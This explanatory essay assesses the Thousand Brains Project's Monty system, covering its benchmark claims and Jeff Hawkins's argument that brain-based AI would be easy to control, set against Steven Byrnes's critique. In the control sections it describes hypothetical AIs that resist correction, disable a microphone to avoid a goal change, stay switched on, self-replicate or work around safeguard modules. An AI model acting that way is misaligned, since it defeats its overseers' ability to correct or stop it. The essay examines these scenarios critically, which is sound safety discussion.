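The researchers put considerable effort into tuning the vision transformers, but they did not add altered copies of the training images, for example with different colours or cropping. Engineers often do this when a data set is small. The researchers decided against it so that both systems would learn from the same data.

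Deep-learning systems built specifically to estimate an object's pose would also be a more demanding comparison for Monty on rotation than general image classifiers such as vision transformers. The benchmark site BOP ranks these systems on *YCB-V*, a data set that uses YCB objects. For objects that the systems had not seen in training, Nvidia's FoundationPose has an average recall of 0.882, where 1 would be perfect. For objects seen in training, the best score that BOP lists is 0.938. These scores can't be compared with Monty's because the tasks and measures are different, so a fair comparison would require running such a system on Monty's task.

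The comparison provides even less evidence about the limits of language models, because the deep networks in it were image classifiers learning 77 objects.

The paper says its main purpose was not to prove Monty superior to all other learning systems, and it calls Monty an imperfect version of what the Thousand Brains Project eventually wants to build. The project's forum post announcing the paper, *Major Milestone Alert*, made stronger claims, saying that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers" and is "eight orders of magnitude more efficient".

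### Learning one object at a time

Neural networks often forget objects they learned earlier when they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. People don't usually forget what a fork looks like when they learn about spoons. A network uses the same weights to recognise many different objects, so adjusting them for a new object can make it worse at recognising earlier ones.

Leadholm and his colleagues tested this by teaching the 77 objects one at a time, without repeating any. After each new object, they tested the system on everything it had been taught. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly as the number of objects grew, and mainly because some of them were similar. The pre-trained vision transformer catastrophically forgot earlier objects.

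Monty succeeds because it creates a separate model for every new object, so learning about a spoon doesn't alter anything it has stored about a fork. Its growing memory doesn't seem to be the only reason for its success, since after all 77 objects it held about 4 million stored numbers, compared with the vision transformer's 86 million weights. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which a similar system resisted forgetting with a fixed amount of memory.

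But the vision transformer had little protection against forgetting. The researchers stopped training on each object once the network got 90 per cent of its training images right, because pushing for higher accuracy made forgetting worse. They did not test the usual remedies, though the paper cites research on two kinds. One is replay, in which the network trains on some old examples alongside new ones. The other penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

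An even simpler option is to keep the pre-trained network's weights fixed, store the network's internal description of each training image, and identify a new image by finding the closest stored description. Learning a new object would only add descriptions, so it wouldn't overwrite anything, much as in Monty. The experiment therefore shows that Monty's design avoids forgetting and that ordinary training doesn't, but not that systems built on deep networks have to forget.

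### The 528-million-fold saving

*Thousand-Brains Systems* measures the computation needed for training in arithmetic operations. Monty used about 528 million times fewer operations than the pre-trained vision transformer and about 34,000 times fewer than the one trained from scratch. The paper misprints the second ratio as "34,0000", but it can be worked out from the number of images processed. Pre-training processed 14 million images 90 times each, while training from scratch processed 1,078 images 75 times each. The first total is about 15,600 times the second, and 528 million divided by 15,600 is about 34,000.

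The larger ratio counts all the computation used in pre-training toward one small task. That is fair for a system built from scratch and used only for these 77 objects. But pre-training taught the network to distinguish more than 21,000 categories, and engineers can reuse it for many other tasks without repeating the pre-training. The extra training on household objects went through the 1,078 images 25 times, a third as often as training from scratch, so it took about 11,000 times as much computation as Monty used.

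By the paper's estimates, Monty learned all 77 objects with about as many operations as it takes to run the vision transformer on seven images. A fairer comparison is with the alternative that leaves the network's weights unchanged and runs it once on every training image. That would still take about 150 times as much computation as Monty's training, a large difference but much smaller than the headline figure.

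In the Thousand Brains Project talk *2026 and Beyond* (2025), Hawkins listed low power and minimal training data among the principles of the neocortex. But Monty's saving in electricity has not yet been measured. A computer's energy use depends on its hardware and how much data it moves, as well as how much computation it does, and vision transformers run on chips designed for their kind of arithmetic. To know how much power Monty saves, someone would have to measure both systems while they run.

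When recognising 77 objects, Monty was at least as accurate as the vision transformers for a given amount of computation, and did better still when it could move around. However, the computation it needs for recognition rises in proportion to the number of objects it knows. A forum member asked what would happen with 21,000 categories, about 270 times as many. A team member guessed that a single learning module should know between 10 and 100 objects, and said that Monty currently adds memory without limit. If its memory kept growing at the present rate, Monty would have to store more than a billion numbers to know 21,000 objects. The team hopes to avoid this by merging similar models and reusing the parts that objects share, but it has yet to show that the methods this depends on work at that scale.

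### What Monty has learned since

The 2025 paper acknowledges that Monty had not been tested on several abilities that matter for general intelligence: handling objects that move or contain other objects, taking actions that change the world, and learning without labels.

Learning without labels may be the most essential ability, because nobody tells a child which object she is holding or how many degrees she has turned it. Monty is designed to do this by first trying to recognise the object and its pose, and only then adding what it has sensed to a model. But a recognition mistake could add parts of a mug to the model of a bowl, and the published accuracy figures don't show how often this would happen.

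Progress on compound objects has been slow. In *Modeling and Evaluating Compositional Object Representations*, a September 2025 video from the Thousand Brains Project, the team was still discussing how to measure success and which data to use. It was debugging its models of compound objects in April 2026. The theory so far explains only how a system learns fixed structures. The project's *Object Behaviors* proposes extending it to objects that move or change, such as a stapler that opens or a traffic light.

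The team has also worked with real hardware. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) lists a robot hackathon and work on ultrasound. These are useful first steps, but the project does not seem to have published accuracy figures for them that are comparable to the simulator results. In the Thousand Brains Project's *Monty's Capabilities* (2025), written that December, Leadholm still organized his description of Monty under the strengths that the paper had tested in July, from rapid learning to computational efficiency.

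Independent tests are scarce. Taegeon Park, an undergraduate researcher, tried Monty on rotated characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting from many alphabets, and described the results in the forum thread *Why is Monty showing poor rotation robustness in Omniglot tests*. In one run, Park rotated 25 Korean characters by different amounts, in steps of 15 degrees, and Monty identified only eight correctly.

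Clay suspected that the failure came from Park's settings, which apparently limited Monty to rotations in steps of 45 degrees instead of letting it infer them from what it sensed. The results partly fit her explanation. Monty got six of nine characters right at multiples of 45 degrees and only two of sixteen at other angles, but it failed at 90 and 270 degrees, which the settings should have included. Park suspected that rotating the images had damaged their thin strokes. This was a small test with modified code, so it is weak evidence about Monty's performance on the household objects. Repeating it with the setting Clay recommended would show how much of the failure was due to Monty itself.

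## The claim that brain-based AI would be easier to control

Hawkins thinks that an intelligent machine modelled on the neocortex would not turn against people, because it would have no wishes of its own. In *A Thousand Brains* he compares the neocortex to a map. He told the podcaster Guy Kawasaki that people can use a map to wage war or to trade goods, but the map has no desire to do either. The neocortex likewise holds a model of the world and can work out how to reach a goal, but the goal comes from somewhere else.

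Hawkins says people's goals come largely from what he calls the "old brain", the structures beneath the neocortex that govern hunger, sex, fear and other basic functions. His book gives the example of a hungry person who knows two ways to reach food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The neocortex supplies both routes without ranking them. When the person thinks of the tigers, older structures release chemicals that make the person reject the route across the field.

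The Thousand Brains Project isn't copying those structures. Hawkins told The Jim Rutt Show that his colleagues did not want to emulate the amygdala, which he associates with fear and aggression, and that there was "no risk in itself in what we're doing". He added that someone would have to give the machines their tasks, and that people had to be careful about that.

Hawkins told Sima in *'AI will not destroy humanity'*, a Jiemian News interview, that people could use AI for misinformation and warfare, but that he saw no "direct existential risk" to humanity. In *Jeff Hawkins*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that the real danger was self-replication. He compared it to an engineered virus and said that nobody should ever build a machine that copies itself.

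The map analogy can seem to support three claims: that the machine has no drives of its own, that people can reliably set its goals, and that people can inspect what it knows. Each could be true even if the others were false.

### Whether the machine would have drives

The most detailed response comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed *A Thousand Brains* in 2021 and says Hawkins first interested him in the idea that neuroscience might lead to AGI. Byrnes accepts that intelligence and goals are separate, and thinks Hawkins is broadly right to divide the brain into a part that learns and a part that motivates.

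Byrnes would divide the brain differently from Hawkins, though. The neocortex isn't simply new, since birds and reptiles have a related structure, and it can't work without older structures such as the thalamus. Byrnes therefore groups together everything that starts out useless and learns during life, which includes the neocortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and parts of several other structures. The hypothalamus and brainstem fall outside this group and steer what it learns. The amygdala, which Hawkins gives as an example of what to leave out, is thus one of the learning parts.

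None of this undermines Hawkins's basic point that there is no obvious reason why a machine that learned as the neocortex does should also acquire a person's anger or hunger for status. But a machine with only a model of the world would not act. Hawkins writes that nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying around in the sunlight. He conceded on the Lex Fridman Podcast that one could argue a neocortex "won't be useful unless I give it some agency". A useful machine will need something in place of the old brain, which the map analogy leaves out.

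One way around the problem would be to build a system that only makes predictions and answers questions. Byrnes was once enthusiastic about this idea but is now much less so. He argues that to solve a hard problem, a system has to choose which line of thought to pursue and when to give up on one, and he thinks people learn to do this through reward. Like Hawkins, he also expects people to demand robots that act.

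### Whether people could set its goals

Byrnes calls the missing part the Judge. The modelling part proposes plans, and the Judge approves or rejects them. He thinks nobody knows what code to put in the Judge.

Suppose robots are building a habitat on Mars. They need a machine that makes oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that they don't have. The Judge has to favour promising ideas for finding one. But Byrnes argues that if the Judge understood lubricants, it would be an intelligent machine that needed goals of its own, and the problem would start again. He therefore assumes that the Judge is a fairly simple program that starts with a high score for the finished habitat. When the modelling part predicts that an oxygen machine would help to produce the habitat, the Judge stores a high score for the pattern of activity that represents oxygen machines. It later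 does the same for gears and lubricants, without understanding what the patterns mean.

This can go wrong even if everybody means well. The programmers may reward the wrong thing, which researchers call outer misalignment. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company and is rewarded only for raising the share price. It makes good decisions for a year or two, then learns to hack the stock exchange and stop anyone from correcting the price. The stored scores may also differ from the verdicts the Judge would give if it saw the results, which researchers call inner misalignment. Byrnes's example is Hawkins himself, who describes in his book how the neocortex can thwart the old brain and thinks that it should. Byrnes finds it odd that Hawkins plans to defeat his own built-in motives but doesn't expect a machine to do the same.

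A reader of the review objected that the Judge could be a complicated neural network trained to recognise patterns, with no motives. Byrnes was open to this but asked how anyone would train it. A programmer might collect 5,000 examples of a machine accepting correction and 5,000 of it refusing, but Byrnes couldn't say whether that would work.

A harmless goal can also lead to harmful intermediate ones. Byrnes borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. Its owner walks over to ask for tea instead. The robot predicts that if it hears the request, it will start to want tea and won't fetch the coffee. Its Judge still scores plans by whether they produce coffee, so it rejects that outcome and approves turning off the microphone. Similar reasoning favours plans in which the robot stays switched on, acquires resources and copies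 itself, because these steps help with almost any goal. Byrnes credits this idea, known as instrumental convergence, to the researcher Steve Omohundro.

Hawkins considers such cases in his book and thinks they depend on two improbable things. The first is that a machine would accept one request and ignore all later ones. He asks why anyone would design it that way, but the coffee robot ignores people even though nobody designed it to. The second is that the machine could prevent every human effort to stop it. Hawkins says that to do this, it would need to control most of the world's communications, production and transport, or have a means of blackmail such as nuclear weapons, which is why launching a nuclear missile requires several people.

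Hawkins's argument is a better reason to doubt that AI will wipe out humanity than to believe that it will be easy to control. A machine that tries to avoid being switched off may well fail, and the machine that runs a company in Byrnes's scenario threatens humanity only after a long run of successes that includes a pandemic and the hacking of military robots. But people could lose control of a machine that runs a company or a power station without humanity coming close to extinction.

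Byrnes doesn't claim that every goal leads to resistance, since a robot that wanted to do whatever its owner currently wanted would bring the tea. But installing a goal may be a gradual and error-prone process, and a robot with a slightly wrong goal could behave like the coffee robot. A better understanding of the world wouldn't necessarily help. A robot with a rich model of people would know that its owner now preferred tea, but on Hawkins's own account knowledge supplies no motives, including any motive to avoid harming people.

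Hawkins would add safeguards, and his example is his car, which follows his instructions until it detects that he is about to hit something and then brakes. Byrnes also favours safeguards, especially while a machine is still learning and might do damage by accident. But a car doesn't look for ways around its brakes, whereas a robot with a reason to copy itself might look for ways around a simple module that programmers added to stop it from copying its software. The module would have to withstand a machine far more intelligent than itself, and Byrnes thinks it would probably fail eventually unless the robot also wanted to keep it.

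Both men regard self-replicating machines as dangerous, but they disagree about whether a machine would start to copy itself without anyone asking it to. Hawkins has in mind a factory that mines its own materials and builds more factories, which he doesn't expect within a hundred years. But software can copy itself onto any computer it can get into.

### How Hawkins has answered his critics

Hawkins doesn't seem to have replied to Byrnes in public. He came closest on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he called how to build in safeguards "a very interesting problem" but still rejected the idea that a machine would disobey because it had come up with its own goals. He said he was confident because he understood the mechanism, just as he knows when he builds a computer that no program can make it add another register (a small unit of storage in the processor).

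That is true of the hardware, but what a computer does also depends on its software. Hawkins said in the same interview that he couldn't predict what people would use a computer for. The plans a learning machine forms are more like the software. Someone could understand the learning procedure perfectly and still not foresee a particular plan.

The neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris pressed Hawkins on this claim in the 2021 Making Sense episode *The Future of Intelligence*. According to the blog post *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that their makers couldn't follow what was happening inside them, and that there must be countless ways to create danger by accident. Hawkins later told Fridman that Harris was relying on intuition, while he himself was talking about something he was building.

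In the debate with Harris, Hawkins also said that people could make bad computers or bad cars, "but we don't do that". The blogger replied that norms can fall away, and that we should be afraid if norms are all that protects us. Hawkins told Harris that he worried about the matter a lot and didn't want to do something stupid. But Monty's code is open-source, so even with good intentions he can't control what others do with it.

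### The goals that Monty already sets

Unlike a map, which someone else draws, Monty has to build its own models by moving a sensor, so part of the system must decide where the sensor goes next. Clay and colleagues assign this decision partly to the learning modules. If a module's two leading hypotheses are a mug and a can of soup, it can propose moving the sensor to where the mug's handle should be. The motor system then carries out the movement without a model of either object.

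The design lets modules break goals into smaller ones. Clay and colleagues give the example of a person who wants more energy, which they call an "innate requirement". A module that models alertness would set the goal of making coffee and pass it to a module that models the kitchen, which would call on another that models the coffee machine. Eventually the goals would be simple enough for the motor system to carry out. The team also expects later versions of Monty to use reinforcement learning and to change things in the world, but in 2025 Clay told The Jim Rutt Show that the system was mostly sensing.

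Hawkins is right that Monty has no desire to survive, and a target position for a camera is nothing like one. But the argument about the coffee robot concerns intermediate goals, which these modules are meant to produce. If a future version had a model of itself that included its off switch, it could arrive at "stay switched on" as a step towards making coffee, by the same procedure that led it to the coffee machine. Unlike a map, the system would choose the steps towards a goal, though it would still need to be given that goal.

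One possible advantage of the design is that modules send their goals in the same standard format as their other messages, so programmers could record every goal and look for worrying ones. That would be easier than guessing a system's intentions from its behaviour, provided the goals remained simple enough for people to understand.

### Whether people could read its knowledge

Monty's present models are easy to inspect. Because each is an explicit three-dimensional graph, a programmer can draw the model of a mug on a screen and see whether the handle is missing. Researchers can find some structure inside language models too, as Qin and colleagues did with family relationships, but they had to run experiments to find it.

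This readability may not last. Clay and colleagues say they chose explicit graphs partly to make the system easier to visualise and debug. They might later replace such parts with "more powerful, albeit more inscrutable neural components", but intend to wait until these are necessary. If the graphs are too limited for language or abstract ideas, the team may have to choose between a system people can read and one that is generally intelligent.

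A brain-based AI could also be too large to inspect. In *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years* (2019), Byrnes pointed out that on Hawkins's theory a brain has separate entries for a folded shirt, a wet shirt and even a shirt on the floor as it feels under part of the left foot, rather than a single entry for "shirt". An investigator could interpret an unfamiliar entry by tracing it to the first time it became active, or to the words and images connected with it. Byrnes guessed that interpreting one second of a humanlike machine's thought this way might take 1,000 person-years without help from other AI systems. His guess concerns a full-scale copy of the brain's method, which Monty is not, but Monty would also have many more models to inspect if thousands of modules each learned their own.

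Even if people could read a robot's model of a kitchen perfectly, they would also need to read its goals and the scores it gives to different plans to know what it was going to do there.

Nobody seems to have tested whether Monty is easier to control than other AI systems. The project's published experiments measured how well Monty recognises objects and how efficiently it learns them. One useful test would be to give a later version a task in a simulated room, change the task halfway through and see whether it complies, including when it can predict the change and prevent it. Researchers could also check whether people who inspect its models and goals predict its behaviour better than people who only watch it. Today's Monty would probably pass the first test, but only because it has no model of its operators or its off switch.

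### Machines that outlive humanity

Hawkins's plans for intelligent machines go beyond useful tools. The last part of *A Thousand Brains* argues that we should try to preserve human knowledge in case humanity doesn't survive. He proposes putting satellites in orbit around the sun and sending them a copy of Wikipedia every day. He also proposes placing objects around the sun that block its light in an unmistakably artificial pattern, so distant astronomers could tell that intelligent beings had lived here.

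He also wants intelligent machines to travel through the galaxy, carrying human knowledge and adding to it. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that they would be like children who represent us but don't have our limits. He said that if he were one of the last two people on Earth, he would feel better knowing that such machines had left. On The Jim Rutt Show he said that humanity could preserve both its biology and its knowledge, but that the two aims conflict and he cares about the knowledge. He calls these chapters the best part of the book, though he was advised to leave them out.

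Readers have been less sure. Deerwester (2024), in *A Thousand Brains*, quotes Hawkins offering a choice between a future driven by knowledge and one driven by the copying of genes. He recoiled from the sentence, but said this was not because he disagreed, at least not yet. A designer's *Reading Notes* on Hawkins's book describe its third part as "speculative/philosophical advocacy". Daniel Faggella, who asks what kinds of intelligence would deserve to steer the future after humanity, interviewed Hawkins for The Trajectory's *Jeff Hawkins*.

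The hope is hard to reconcile with Hawkins's argument that intelligent machines are safe because they have no goals except those that people give them. A machine light years from Earth would have to pursue its goals for centuries without anyone to correct it, and after humanity's end nobody would be left to try. It would need to keep itself running and find its own energy and materials. To last for millions of years, it would probably also have to build its own replacements, and Hawkins says nobody should ever create machines that can replicate themselves.
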